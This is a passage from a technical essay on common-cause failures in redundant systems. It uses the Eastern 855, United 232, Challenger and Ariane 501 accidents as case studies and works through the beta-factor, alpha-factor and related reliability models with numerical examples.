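These studies help an applicant decide whether multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant components is defensible, but they do not estimate the probability of shared causes that nobody has found. The nuclear industry usually adds an estimated term for those undiscovered causes, while the aviation method relies on finding and removing shared causes.

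Another safeguard applies when two failures together can cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The analyst must assume that the hidden failure has already happened and show that the chance of the other is still on the order of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less. This limits the effect of misjudging the hidden failure's probability. It protects less against a shared cause, because the estimate for the second failure normally comes from its ordinary failure rate.

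The FAA also warns that meeting the billion-hour figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It has kept the numbers unchanged since Concorde because it considers the safety record in service acceptable. That record is good evidence for the whole process of design rules, inspection and calculation, but weaker evidence for the multiplication alone, since the other parts of the process could account for most of the safety.

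The calculation leaves out human error because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on the mistakes of crews or mechanics. Applicants must consider the errors they can reasonably anticipate, but may otherwise assume that people do reasonable maintenance tasks correctly.

### Eastern 855: three engines without oil seals

On 5 May 1983 an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 jet left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board, and all three of its engines lost their oil. In its *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984), the US National Transportation Safety Board traced the loss to routine maintenance the night before.

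Each engine had a chip detector, a magnetic plug in the oil line that catches metal particles, which are an early sign of internal damage. Two O-ring seals keep oil from leaking around the plug. After several engine failures in 1981, the manufacturer recommended inspecting the plugs about every 25 flight hours. Eastern had been inspecting them about every 90 hours and changed to about every 22. More frequent inspections made mechanics more likely to catch a failing engine, but also gave them about four times as many chances to make the same mistake on all three engines in one night.

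Mechanics usually took replacement plugs, with the seals already fitted, from a cabinet in the foreman's office. That night the cabinet was empty, so one of them drew three plugs from the stock room for the first time. The plugs came in sealed plastic and were tagged as serviceable, but they had no seals. He fitted two of them by feel in the light of his vehicle's headlights. A second mechanic fitted the third plug to the tail engine and did not check for seals either. They then turned each engine over with its starter for about 10 seconds, saw no leak and signed off the work.

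Two mechanics worked on the engines, but their work was not independent because both had learned the same habit. Eastern's written procedure told mechanics to replace the seals at every inspection, but the night shift's general foreman did not know of any who routinely did so. The leak check had a similar weakness because the procedure gave no minimum time. Both men thought 10 seconds was enough, so the same short test missed the fault three times.

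About 20 minutes into the flight, a warning light showed low oil pressure in the tail engine. The crew shut the engine down and turned back toward Miami. Then the lights for the other two engines came on, and all three gauges showed no oil. The crew told air traffic control that they suspected the indications were faulty, because the chance of all three engines running out of oil was "almost nil". The captain later put it at "one in millions".

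The crew considered a shared cause, but only in the instruments. They asked maintenance staff whether the gauges had a common electrical supply, learned that they did, and found nothing wrong with the circuit breaker. If the engines had been independent, a shared instrument fault would have been by far the better explanation. Five minutes after the crew reported the readings, a second engine failed, and the third failed five minutes later. The airplane glided to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the tail engine, which they had shut down before it was badly damaged. They landed safely on that engine alone.

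The product rule would have greatly underestimated the risk of mechanics leaving the seals off all three engines. Eastern estimated that its mechanics had changed more than 100,000 plugs since October 1981. The NTSB lists four earlier flights in that period with missing seals, or about one in every 25,000 changes. If the omissions had been independent, all three engines would have lacked seals once in about 16 trillion inspections, and Eastern had carried out roughly 33,000.

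The earlier incidents gave little direct warning of a triple failure. In a later letter, the NTSB counted 12 cases of oil loss at Eastern in under two years. Eight led to the shutdown of one engine, and none stopped more than one. Eight more incidents followed a revision of the procedure in December 1981, and each time both the airline and the FAA blamed an individual mechanic, treating the mistakes as separate events. An analyst who asked what the mechanics had in common might have noticed that they all expected someone else to fit the seals.

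The engine failures on Eastern 855 had a shared cause. No engine damaged another, and nothing struck the airplane from outside. The University of Bielefeld's *The Eastern Airlines L1011 Common Mode Engine Failure* classes the event as a common-mode failure caused by maintenance. Eastern afterwards packaged the seals separately from the plugs, so that mechanics had to fit them, and required the leak check to last at least 30 seconds. Both changes address the root cause. US rules for long overwater flights now also address the coupling, by restricting work on identical critical systems during the same maintenance visit. One exception allows the work if different technicians do it, but that alone would not have prevented the mistake at Miami.

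### United 232: three hydraulic systems and one burst engine

The DC-10 also had three engines, one of them in the tail. Its pilots could move the control surfaces only with hydraulic power, so its designers provided three hydraulic systems, any one of which was enough to continue the flight and land. Each drew power from a different engine, and backup pumps could transfer power between systems without mixing their fluid.

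The designers had considered flying debris. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), they ran the first system's lines down the left side of the fuselage, the third system's down the right, and the second system's behind the wing, away from fragments of the wing engines. In the tail, they stopped the third system's lines short of the area most exposed to the tail engine. The manufacturer had shown the FAA that the design met a rule that no single engine failure could jeopardize safe operation.

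On 19 July 1989, at 37,000 feet, the disk that held the fan blades of United 232's tail engine broke apart. Fragments tore through the tail, and within moments the gauges for all three hydraulic systems showed no pressure or fluid. An off-duty instructor traveling as a passenger helped the crew steer by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but the airplane broke up on landing. By the official count, 111 of the 296 people on board died.

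The disk had a flaw from its manufacture, a small region with too much nitrogen. A crack started there early in the disk's life and grew over more than 15,000 flights. United's inspectors missed the crack when they last examined the disk, 760 flights before the accident, although it was already about half an inch long.

In this case, a single external event disabled all three hydraulic systems. They had no common defect, and none caused another to fail, but all had lines within reach of the same engine. A common-mode study of pumps, fluid and maintenance would have found nothing wrong, whereas a particular-risk study examines what a burst engine would hit. The designers had considered this risk, but underestimated how widely the fragments could spread and how much energy they would carry.

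Investigators and critics disagree about what to blame. The NTSB named the probable cause as United's failure to allow adequately for human limitations in its inspections, which let the crack go unnoticed. It also found that the debris exceeded the protection built into the hydraulic systems. In *case study united airlines 232*, the pilot and writer James Albright argues that the accident began with the FAA's approach to certification, because losing one engine should never have disabled all the airplane's hydraulics. His argument addresses the coupling between the hydraulic systems rather than the root cause the NTSB identified. It applies more widely, because inspectors cannot find every crack and the same layout left the airplane vulnerable to engine bursts from other causes. But inspection also protects against damage that no arrangement of pipes can contain, so airplanes need both careful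 inspection and a safer hydraulic layout.

The manufacturer later added a valve that closes off part of the third system if its fluid level drops, so a break in the tail no longer drains the whole system. The valve removes some of the coupling without making any engine or pipe more reliable.

The one-in-a-billion calculation would not cover this accident even today. The FAA excludes engine rotor bursts from the probability requirement and handles them under separate design rules because the path of the fragments is hard to predict. A figure of one in a billion for losing all hydraulics therefore covers only the causes that remain in the calculation.

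### The Shuttle's paired seals and power units

The Space Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters consisted of steel segments, and crews assembled the final joints between them at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each of these joints against hot gas. The secondary ring was meant to hold the seal if the primary ring failed.

When a booster ignited, internal pressure pushed its walls outward and bent the joint. Tests in the 1970s showed that this bending, which engineers called joint rotation, opened the gap that the rings filled, although designers had expected pressure to close it. The rotation could lift the secondary ring away from the metal it was supposed to seal. The secondary ring could probably still take over if the primary failed in the first fraction of a second, but after that the joint had already rotated and the backup might no longer work.

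NASA first classified the joint in the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters as redundant. In December 1982 it changed the classification to a single point of failure, meaning that the loss of one seal could destroy the vehicle. In March 1983 it waived its requirement for a backup and kept flying the shuttle. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that some engineers and managers had continued to treat the joint as redundant.

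On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning, because cold rubber springs back slowly and might not fill the gap as it opened. Thiokol's managers overruled them. One reason they gave NASA was that if the primary ring did not seat, the secondary would. Gas escaped through a joint in the right booster, and the Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

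The O-rings failed from a shared cause, not because the primary ring damaged the secondary. The pressure that loaded the primary ring also moved the metal away from the secondary, and the cold stiffened both. In the terms Rubel used for nuclear plants, the demand on the seals triggered the flaw. Even if each ring had passed a test at rest in a warm workshop, engineers would have learned little about the chance that both would hold at ignition.

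Columbia had come close to another joint failure two years earlier. The Shuttle had three auxiliary power units, small hydrazine-fueled turbines that drove the hydraulic pumps for its control surfaces. As Columbia landed from mission STS-9 on 8 December 1983, hydrazine leaked from two of the three units and caught fire. Both shut down within minutes of touchdown. Investigators traced the leaks to corrosion cracks in the same part of each unit, the fuel injection tube.

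The leaks had a shared cause, since both units had the same design, material and fuel. But a cascade could have followed, because a fire in one unit can damage equipment nearby. A single event can therefore fit more than one category, so an analyst needs to know the mechanism before choosing a model. Partial failures are also useful evidence. All three units kept working until the wheels had stopped, so a record of only total losses of hydraulic power would have omitted the leaks.

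### Ariane 501: two computers with the same program

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket flew for the first time on 4 June 1996. Two inertial reference units measured its motion and reported its position to the main computer. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over. Both had identical hardware and software.

About 37 seconds after the main engine of the first Ariane 5 rocket ignited in 1996, the program in the backup navigation unit tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a space that was too small for it. The unit treated this as a hardware fault and shut itself down. The active unit ran the same calculation on nearly the same data and shut down within a tenth of a second. Its last output was a diagnostic message, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and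 the rocket turned so sharply that it broke up, destroying the four scientific satellites it carried.

Engineers had taken the program from Ariane 4, whose slower horizontal acceleration kept the number within range. They had protected some conversions but left others, including this one, unprotected because they judged the values physically limited or the margin large. The calculation served no purpose after liftoff on the new rocket. The inquiry board also criticized the practice of shutting a unit down after any such error. Shutting down makes sense when the likely fault is a random breakdown in one computer, because a healthy second unit can take over.

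Both units failed from a shared cause, and the failure then cascaded through the main computer and the nozzles and destroyed the rocket. Once the first unit had failed on that trajectory, the probability that the second would fail was practically 1, so ten more copies would not have helped. Identical software given identical inputs normally sits at the upper Fréchet bound, where a spare adds no protection. A second program from a different team might have avoided the error, though experiments show that independently written programs can also fail on the same inputs.

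Ground tests for Ariane 5 used simulated outputs in place of the real units. A simulated flight with the real units and Ariane 5's own trajectory could have revealed the fault before launch, whether the rocket carried one unit or two. Testing and review therefore protect against this kind of failure better than duplication does.

### What the Shuttle's risk figures show

Before Challenger, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, pointed out that at that rate NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Working engineers gave him figures closer to 1 in 100. Assessments after the accident, and eventually the flight record, were much closer to the engineers' estimates.

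| Estimate | Basis | Chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management, before Challenger | Managers' judgment | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, as Feynman reported | Engineers' judgment | About 1 in 100 |
| Study for NASA, 1995 | Probabilistic risk assessment | About 1 in 130 |
| NASA, for the last flights | Probabilistic risk assessment | About 1 in 90 |
| NASA, looking back at the early flights | The same model, with later knowledge | About 1 in 10 |
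| Flight record, 1981 to 2011 | Two losses in 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

If the managers had been right, the chance of losing at least two Shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. Their figure was at least hundreds of times too low, and perhaps 10,000 times too low for the early flights.

The managers did not get the figure of 1 in 100,000 by multiplying failure probabilities through a fault tree, so this gap cannot be attributed to an assumption of independence. Feynman traced the figure to judgments about what a crewed vehicle ought to achieve. NASA argued in one document that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

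Challenger had a backup seal that people trusted, although the same conditions could defeat both seals. Columbia's heat shield had no backup, and the shuttle broke up in February 2003 because insulating foam had damaged the shield on its wing during launch. Even if neglected dependence completely explains Challenger, Columbia alone amounts to one loss in 135 flights, about 740 times the managers' rate. An estimate from one event is very uncertain, but even the lowest rate reasonably compatible with that event, about 1 in 5,000, is nearly twenty times the managers' rate.

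Dependence can therefore account for at most part of the gap, and two accidents are too few to show how large a part. NASA's last assessments also found that some leading risks were single events for which the Shuttle had no backup, such as an orbital debris strike on the heat shield or a main engine breaking apart. Correcting every AND gate in the model would not have changed the estimates of those risks. Challenger does support the narrower conclusion that after NASA reclassified the joint in 1982, nobody should have relied on the second seal when arguing for a launch.

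### Borrowing the nuclear industry's data

After Challenger, NASA returned to probabilistic risk assessment, and nuclear specialists helped write its 2002 guide to the method. NASA could adopt the nuclear industry's parametric models, such as the beta factor, but it had few failures of its own from which to estimate their parameters. The Shuttle's three power units accumulated about 400 unit-flights over 135 flights, and STS-9 was a rare case in which two failed together. The NRC had collected failure reports from around 100 US reactors over many years, so NASA's analysts used generic factors from nuclear records for spacecraft parts.

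James Stott and other NASA safety engineers examined this practice in *Common Cause Failure Modeling* (2010). They pointed out that the nuclear factors depend on assumptions about how plants test their standby equipment. Crews may test all the pumps in a group together or in turn, and the two schemes need different formulas for converting failure counts into probabilities. Spacecraft components aren't tested either way in flight, so an analyst who copies both the factor and the formula also adopts an assumption about testing that doesn't hold for the mission.

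Common-cause factors borrowed from nuclear plants could be too high for one spacecraft system and too low for another. Nuclear data come largely from pumps, valves and diesel generators that stand idle for weeks and then have to start. Many of their joint failures arise from repeated maintenance by the same crews, which ends for a spacecraft at launch. But launch shakes every component at once, radiation reaches all of them, and no one can repair the first failure before the second occurs. The size of the nuclear database does not reduce this uncertainty.

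Still, leaving the term out amounts to setting it to zero, and Eastern 855, STS-9 and Ariane 501 are all evidence against zero. A borrowed factor is a defensible starting point if the analyst gives it a wide range and checks whether the decision changes across that range. If adding a third unit looks worthwhile only at the low end, the decision depends on a number measured on other machines. The specific causes found at Eastern and on Ariane would need attention in any case, because an engineer could not have learned from a generic factor to look for missing seals or an overflowing number.

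## The beta-factor model

NASA could borrow common-cause factors from nuclear records because nuclear analysts already had models that used them. The simplest of these models needs only one, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of a component's failure probability that comes from causes that disable its whole group. Karl Fleming (1974) proposed the model at the reactor developer General Atomic in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, and presented it at a conference in Pittsburgh in April 1975.

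Analysts at the time could usually find out how often a type of pump or valve failed, but they had few records of two failing together, and those records seldom showed how often the same equipment had worked. With Fleming's model they could take the total failure probability from one source and the shared fraction from another. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), which Fleming helped to write, says that estimates of β did not seem to vary much between very different kinds of component. An analyst with no joint valve failures on record could therefore try a value from pumps. The similarity between estimates is weak support for this practice, because joint failures are so rare that a real difference between pumps and valves would be hard to see.

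### Splitting one probability in two

Let Q be the probability that a component fails when needed, from any cause. The analyst splits it into two parts:

independent part = (1 − β)Q

shared part = βQ

An independent failure disables one unit, and a shared failure disables every unit in the group. Fleming wrote the model in terms of failures per hour, but the same split works for failures per demand. Rausand points out that β is also a conditional probability, the chance that a unit's failure had a shared cause, given that the unit has failed.

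Two units that can each do the job alone now have two ways to fail together. Both may fail independently, or a shared cause may disable both at once:

P(both fail) = ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

Suppose that each unit fails once in 1,000 demands and that a tenth of those failures come from shared causes, so Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1. Then:

P(both fail) = 0.0009² + 0.0001 ≈ 0.000101

That is about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million under independence. Adding the two terms double-counts the case in which both events occur, but the error is less than 1 in 10 billion.

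For three units, any one of which is enough, the independent part is cubed and the shared part stays the same:

P(all three fail) = 0.0009³ + 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001

For three units, the probability that all fail is still about 1 in 10,000, whereas the product rule gives 1 in a billion. Ignoring the one tenth of failures that have a shared cause understates the risk by a factor of 100 for two units and 100,000 for three.

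The model reduces to the product rule when β is 0. At β = 1, the joint probability equals Q, the upper Fréchet bound, so a spare adds no protection. In the first section's example, the second pump failed in 1 of every 20 cases in which the first had failed, which corresponds to a β of about 0.05.

If β is 0.1, the beta-factor model still gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 for five units or fifty, whereas the Reactor Safety Study's geometric mean keeps shrinking with each added unit.

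### A floor that more units cannot lower

The total includes βQ however many units there are, so the calculated risk cannot fall below βQ. One unit fails with probability Q, so redundancy reduces the risk by a factor of at most 1/β. With β at 0.1, any number of identical pumps is at most ten times as safe as one pump. If one pump fails 1,000 times per million demands, adding a second cuts this to 101, and all further pumps together can remove less than one more failure per million.

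The table compares some changes a designer might make to the pair.

| Change to two units with Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1 | Loss of the whole group, per million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 101 |
| Add a third identical unit | 100 |
| Halve β, with Q unchanged | 51 |
| Halve Q, with β unchanged | 50 |
| Cut β to 0.01 | 11 |
| Cut β to 0.01 and add a third identical unit | 10 |

Halving Q or halving β reduces the risk by almost the same amount, because the shared term, βQ, makes up nearly all of it. The costs may differ greatly, however. Halving Q at a constant β means halving both independent and shared failures, while a designer might halve β just by moving one pump to another room, if most of the shared causes are local.

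A third identical unit becomes worthwhile only when β is about as small as Q. If β were 0.001, the pair would fail twice per million demands, and a third unit would halve that. Few real groups have a β near 0.001. A checklist in the standard IEC 61508 assigns values between 0.005 and 0.1, depending on the equipment. The airplane in the previous section, which had three hydraulic systems, needed a β of one in a million to meet its target.

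The floor applies to units that share the same causes of failure. Suppose the designer instead adds a pump of a different type, in another building, that fails once in 100 demands, ten times as often as the others. If its failures are independent of theirs, all three pumps fail together about once per million demands, compared with 100 times per million if the third pump were identical. The designer would have to justify assuming independence, but even if the different pump failed in 1 of every 5 cases in which the others had, all three would fail together only about 20 times per million demands.

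Changing the test schedule can also reduce the shared term. Suppose technicians test each of two standby pumps every four weeks. If they test both on the same day, a shared fault that develops while the pumps stand idle stays hidden for two weeks on average. If they test the pumps alternately, two weeks apart, and check the other pump whenever one fails, the average drops to one week. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide shows that this halves the probability that a shared fault is present when the pumps are needed. The plant needs no new pump and almost no extra tests. The calculation does not cover faults that the tests introduce.

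### Estimating β for a pair

An analyst can estimate β for two-unit groups from two counts. Let n₁ be the number of events in which one unit failed, and n₂ the number in which both did:

β = 2n₂ / (n₁ + 2n₂)

The 2 is there because β is a fraction of component failures, and each double event contains two of them. Suppose that several plants test their pairs of pumps 10,000 times, always testing both pumps together. One pump fails on 18 occasions, and both fail on one. That makes 20 pump failures, 2 of them shared:

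β = 2 / (18 + 2) = 0.1

There were 20,000 individual pump tests, so Q is 20 in 20,000, or 0.001. The shared part, βQ, is then 1 in 10,000, which matches the one double failure in 10,000 joint tests.

The estimate of β did not depend on the number of tests, 10,000. That number is the denominator of both the shared and the total failure probabilities, so it cancels. Analysts could therefore estimate β from event reports that recorded failures but not successes.

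They still have to know how the plants ran their tests. If technicians test one pump at a time and check the other only after a failure, each event starts with one failed pump, and β is simply the proportion of those events in which the other had failed too:

β = n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

With the same counts this gives 1 in 19, or about 0.05. An analyst who has only the counts may not know which formula applies, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of almost two. In this example, the estimate is at least as sensitive to the number of double failures, which was only one. With two, the estimate for joint testing would have been 4 in 22, or 0.18, and with none it would have been zero.

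The guide extends the estimator to larger groups. The analyst divides the number of components that failed in events involving two or more failures by the total number of components that failed. This gives a usable β for a group of any size, but it discards information about how many components failed in each event.

### Partial failures

In the beta-factor model, either one unit fails or all of them do. Real shared causes often disable only some of the units, as with the control rods at Browns Ferry. This difference doesn't matter for a group of two, because any shared failure disables both.

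Consider instead groups of four pumps, tested together 25,000 times, with these results:

| Pumps that failed in the event | Number of events | Pump failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

There were 100 pump failures in 100,000 individual tests, so Q is 0.001. Fifteen of the failures happened in events that involved more than one pump, so β is 0.15. The model therefore predicts that all four pumps will fail together 150 times per million demands. The record contains one such failure in 25,000 tests of all four pumps, or 40 per million, so the model overstates the risk almost fourfold.

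If the plant needs three working pumps, however, any event that disables two or more stops the system. The model still gives about 150 per million, but the record shows six such events, or 240 per million. Treating partial failures as total ones makes the shared events look more severe and less frequent than they are. The model is conservative for large groups, as analysts often describe it, when one surviving unit is enough, but it can be optimistic when the system needs most of its units.

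Published sources differ on how much redundancy makes the model too pessimistic. According to the NRC's guide, experience showed that the model was in some cases only slightly too pessimistic for groups of up to three or four units, and generally too pessimistic for larger groups. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models in the Quantification of Common Cause Failures* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2023) considers the original model suitable for low redundancy, such as one unit needed out of two, and reports that for more redundant systems it predicts lower reliability than is observed in plants. The size of the error depends on how many shared failures are partial, so no single cut-off can hold for all equipment.

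### Units that are not identical

The formula has one Q and one β for the whole group. Suppose an electric pump fails once in 1,000 demands, its steam-driven partner fails once in 100, and the analyst has a β of 0.1. Multiplying β by the electric pump's failure probability gives a shared failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Using the steam-driven pump's failure probability instead gives 1 in 1,000, which would mean that the electric pump never fails alone. The analyst has to choose a value between these or below them, and the model has no rule for choosing it.

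Deciding which components belong in a group raises a similar problem, because different causes can threaten different sets of components. Two pumps may share a manufacturer, for example, while one of them shares a room with a third. Govardhan Rao and colleagues list a 2012 version of the model that lets an analyst assign one failure to several groups.

Rausand notes another common assumption, that removing some units does not change the failure probabilities of the rest. Pumps that share a heavy load violate it, since the others work harder when one stops. Any resulting failures form a cascade, which the analyst should model separately.

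### Why a lower β does not always mean less risk

As with the valves in the first section, β rises when independent failures become rarer but common-cause failures stay as frequent. If better bearings halve the independent failures of the two pumps, β rises from 0.1 to 0.18, even though the pair is slightly safer.

An analyst who updates Q after the improvement but keeps the old β would underestimate the risk by nearly half. The formula would give 55 joint failures per million demands, but the true figure has barely moved, from 101 to 100, because the improvement did not address their main cause.

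Rausand criticizes the model for a related flaw. Removing a shared cause should lower both β and the total failure probability Q, but analysts normally hold Q fixed. The formula then counts the prevented failures as independent failures.

This hardly matters if one pump is enough. If the plant needs both, the probability that at least one fails is roughly (2 − β)Q, or 1,900 per million demands in the original example. Halving the shared failure probability and leaving the independent part unchanged should lower that figure to 1,850, but halving β with Q fixed raises it to 1,950. Analysts can correct for this by recalculating Q, but Rausand says they often forget.

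The C-factor model avoids the problem by expressing the shared part as a fraction C of the independent part:

Q = independent part + C × independent part

Reducing C now reduces Q and leaves the independent part unchanged. The NRC's guide instead describes the C-factor, introduced in 1984, as a way to use brief event reports. Analysts looked at the root cause of each recorded failure and counted those that had disabled several units or, in their judgment, could have done so. This method uses more of the evidence than a count of actual double failures, but the result depends more on the analyst.

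### Why engineers still use it

Ignoring partial failures does not make the beta-factor model less accurate for a pair of similar units, and many safety systems consist of such pairs. The model needs only one additional number, which an engineer can explain in a sentence and estimate with a checklist when records are missing. Rausand calls the beta-factor approach the most commonly used common-cause model.

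Govardhan Rao and colleagues attribute its position largely to IEC 61508, which recommends it and applies to all industries. The standard uses two fractions, because self-tests in electronic equipment reveal some dangerous faults and miss others:

shared failure rate = β × rate of undetected faults + β_D × rate of detected faults

If a self-test detects a fault early, technicians may be able to act before the same cause disables the second unit. Suppose a sensor has one undetected and four detected dangerous faults per million hours, with β = 0.1 for the undetected faults and β_D = 0.05 for the detected ones. The shared failure rate is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 per million hours.

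The model also works as a first screen. It assumes that every shared failure disables all the units. If a system that needs only one working unit meets its target under that assumption, a more detailed model is unlikely to change the decision. If the system misses the target, the analyst has reason to examine how often shared causes leave some units working.

### Correcting for group size

Govardhan Rao and colleagues found 20 versions of the model, many of which adjust it for more than two units. A 1983 version uses a different β for each level of redundancy. The multiple beta-factor model, from 2004, keeps β for pairs and adds a conditional probability for each further unit.

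For three units, let β be the fraction of one unit's failures that it shares with one particular partner. Let β₂ be the probability that a shared cause which has disabled those two also disables the third. Then:

P(shared cause disables all three) = β₂ × βQ

P(shared cause disables at least two) = (3 − 2β₂) × βQ

The second formula comes from counting pairs. Three units form three pairs, and a shared cause disables each pair with probability βQ. Adding these probabilities counts an event three times if it disables all three units, so the probability of such an event must be subtracted twice.

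With Q = 0.001, β = 0.1 and β₂ = 0.5, the shared failures per million demands are:

| System | Original model | Multiple beta-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, one needed | 100 | 100 |
| Three pumps, one needed | 100 | 50 |
| Three pumps, two needed | 100 | 200 |

The original model gives the same answer for all three systems, so it cannot help a designer choose between them. The corrected model does distinguish them. Under it, adding a third pump halves the risk instead of leaving it unchanged, though this is far less than the thousandfold reduction the product rule predicts. A fourth pump would probably help less, because a cause that has disabled three pumps is more likely to be one, such as a flood, that disables all of them.

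The PDS method is a Norwegian approach to computer-based safety systems that Govardhan Rao and colleagues date to 2006. It expresses this correction as a multiplier for each arrangement, so engineers can keep using β and look up the multiplier. With the numbers above, the multiplier on βQ is 0.5 when one pump out of three is enough and 2 when the plant needs two.

The multiplier still depends on β₂, which analysts can estimate only from shared failures in groups of at least three, and such events are scarce. Suppose a database held twelve of them, of which three disabled all three units and nine disabled two. Each triple failure disables three pairs and each double failure disables one, for a total of 18. The third unit also failed in 9 of those 18, so the estimate of β₂ is 0.5. With so few events, values from about 0.15 to 0.8 would be reasonably compatible with the record. The risk of losing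 all three pumps could then be from 15 to 80 per million demands, even if Q and β were known exactly.

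## Alpha factors and other models for larger groups

The beta-factor model and its corrections start from one unit or one pair and extend to larger groups. A more general approach gives a separate probability to each number of units that can fail together, and estimates all of them from failure records. US nuclear analysts mostly use the alpha-factor model for this. The NRC uses it in the risk models it has developed for each operating reactor, according to the Idaho National Laboratory (INL) report *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021).

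### A probability for each combination

Suppose a plant has three similar pumps. Each can fail alone, any two can fail together, or all three can fail together, which makes seven possible combinations. Few plants have enough records to estimate seven probabilities. The basic parameter model, which Ma and colleagues trace to a 1986 proposal by Fleming and others, treats the pumps as interchangeable, so only three probabilities are needed. Q₁ is the probability that one particular pump fails alone, Q₂ the probability that one particular pair fails together while the third pump survives, and Q₃ the probability that all three fail together.

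Pump A belongs to two pairs, so its total failure probability is:

Q = Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃

In a group of four, each pump belongs to three pairs and three triples:

Q = Q₁ + 3Q₂ + 3Q₃ + Q₄

Four pumps form six pairs, so the probability that some pair fails together is 6Q₂. This is easy to confuse with Q₂, the probability that a particular pair fails together, which is one-sixth as large.

The beta-factor model is the special case where Q₂ and Q₃ are zero and Q₄ equals βQ. The product rule is the case where only Q₁ is above zero.

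Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) point out in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* that the basic parameter model describes how often units fail together but not why. An analyst who could list every shared cause and its frequency might not need the model. They also note that the symmetry assumption breaks down when units are in different condition, as when one pump is worn and the others are new. An analyst can then drop the assumption, but the formulas become much more complicated.

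The Qs are hard to estimate directly because records of joint failures are scarce. The alpha-factor model, like the beta-factor model, therefore takes the total failure probability Q from the more plentiful records of single components. It uses the joint records only to estimate what fraction of failure events involve one unit, two units and so on.

### Alpha factors

An alpha factor, α_k, is the fraction of failure events in a group that involve exactly k units. If n₁ is the number of events in which one unit failed, n₂ the number in which two failed, and so on up to the group size m, then:

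α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

The previous section's record of four pumps, tested together 25,000 times, contained 91 failure events. One pump failed in 85 events, two pumps failed in 4, three pumps failed in 1, and all four failed in 1. Dividing each count by 91 gives the alpha factors 0.934, 0.044, 0.011 and 0.011, which add up to 1. Each event counts once, however many pumps it disabled, whereas β was a fraction of failed pumps.

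To get from alpha factors back to probabilities, the analyst first needs the average number of pumps that fail in an event:

α_t = α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃ + 4α₄

Here α_t is 100 failed pumps divided by 91 events, or about 1.10. The fraction of pump failures that happen in events of size k is kα_k / α_t. For triple failures that is 3 in 100. Multiplying by Q, which is 0.001, gives 3 in 100,000 as the probability that pump A fails as part of some triple. Pump A belongs to three triples, so the probability for each one is a third of that:

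Q₃ = 0.00003 / 3 = 0.00001

In general, for a group whose units technicians test together:

Q_k = k × (α_k / α_t) × Q / C

C is the number of sets of k units that include a given unit. For four pumps, it is 1, 3, 3 and 1 for k = 1 to 4. The result for Q₃ matches a direct count of one triple failure in 100,000 opportunities, from 25,000 joint tests with four possible triples in each.

### Why the testing schedule changes the formula

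Suppose that the same 91 events had come from plants that test one pump at a time and check the other three only when one fails. Reliability engineers call this staggered testing, and the formula becomes simpler:

Q_k = α_k × Q / C

The two formulas differ because the test schedule determines how many chances the plants had to discover each kind of fault. Testing four pumps together gives technicians one chance to find a fault that has disabled all four, while spreading the same tests out gives them four chances, since any one test would lead them to the fault. A single discovery therefore points to a rarer fault when the tests are spread out.

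With Q kept at 0.001, the shared events that would stop the system, per million demands, are:

| Pumps the plant needs, out of four | Beta-factor model, pumps tested together | Alpha factors, pumps tested together | Alpha factors, pumps tested in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 150 | 40 | 11 |
| Two | 150 | 80 | 26 |
| Three | 150 | 240 | 114 |

Combinations of separate failures add no more than about 5 per million to any figure in the table. The alpha factors for joint testing reproduce the record exactly because the model has as many free parameters as the record has kinds of event.

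An analyst who applied the joint-testing formula to data from staggered tests would overstate the probability of losing all four pumps by a factor of 3.6, and the opposite mistake would understate it by the same factor. This effect is separate from the benefit of staggered testing described in the previous section, which came from changing how long a shared fault stayed hidden. Here the faults are the same, and the schedule changes only what the count means. An analyst cannot choose the right formula if a database pools plants with different schedules without recording which plant used which.

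For two units the alpha and beta factors carry the same information. With staggered testing β equals α₂. With joint testing:

β = 2α₂ / (1 + α₂)

In the earlier example of 18 single failures and one double failure, α₂ is 1 in 19, or 0.053. This gives a β of 0.053 for staggered testing and 0.1 for joint testing. Both values match the earlier results, so for a pair, an engineer gains nothing by switching models.

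### Greek letters

The multiple Greek letter model keeps β and adds further conditional probabilities. For four pumps, β is the chance that a failed pump shares its failure with at least one other. The next letter, γ, is the chance that at least two others failed, given that at least one did, and δ is the chance that all three others failed, given that at least two did. In the record above, 15 of the 100 failed pumps were in shared events, 7 of those 15 were in events of three or four, and 4 of those 7 were in the event that disabled all four:

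Q₄ = βγδQ = 0.15 × 0.467 × 0.571 × 0.001 = 0.00004

This is 40 per million, as with the alpha factors. The model also treats the units as interchangeable and has the same number of parameters, so with the same data and testing schedule it gives the same point estimates.

An analyst estimates β from the number of failed pumps and alpha factors from the number of events. The 15 failed pumps used to estimate β came from only six events, and pumps that failed in the same event are not independent evidence. Treating them as 15 separate observations makes the estimate look more certain than it is, an error that alpha factors avoid.

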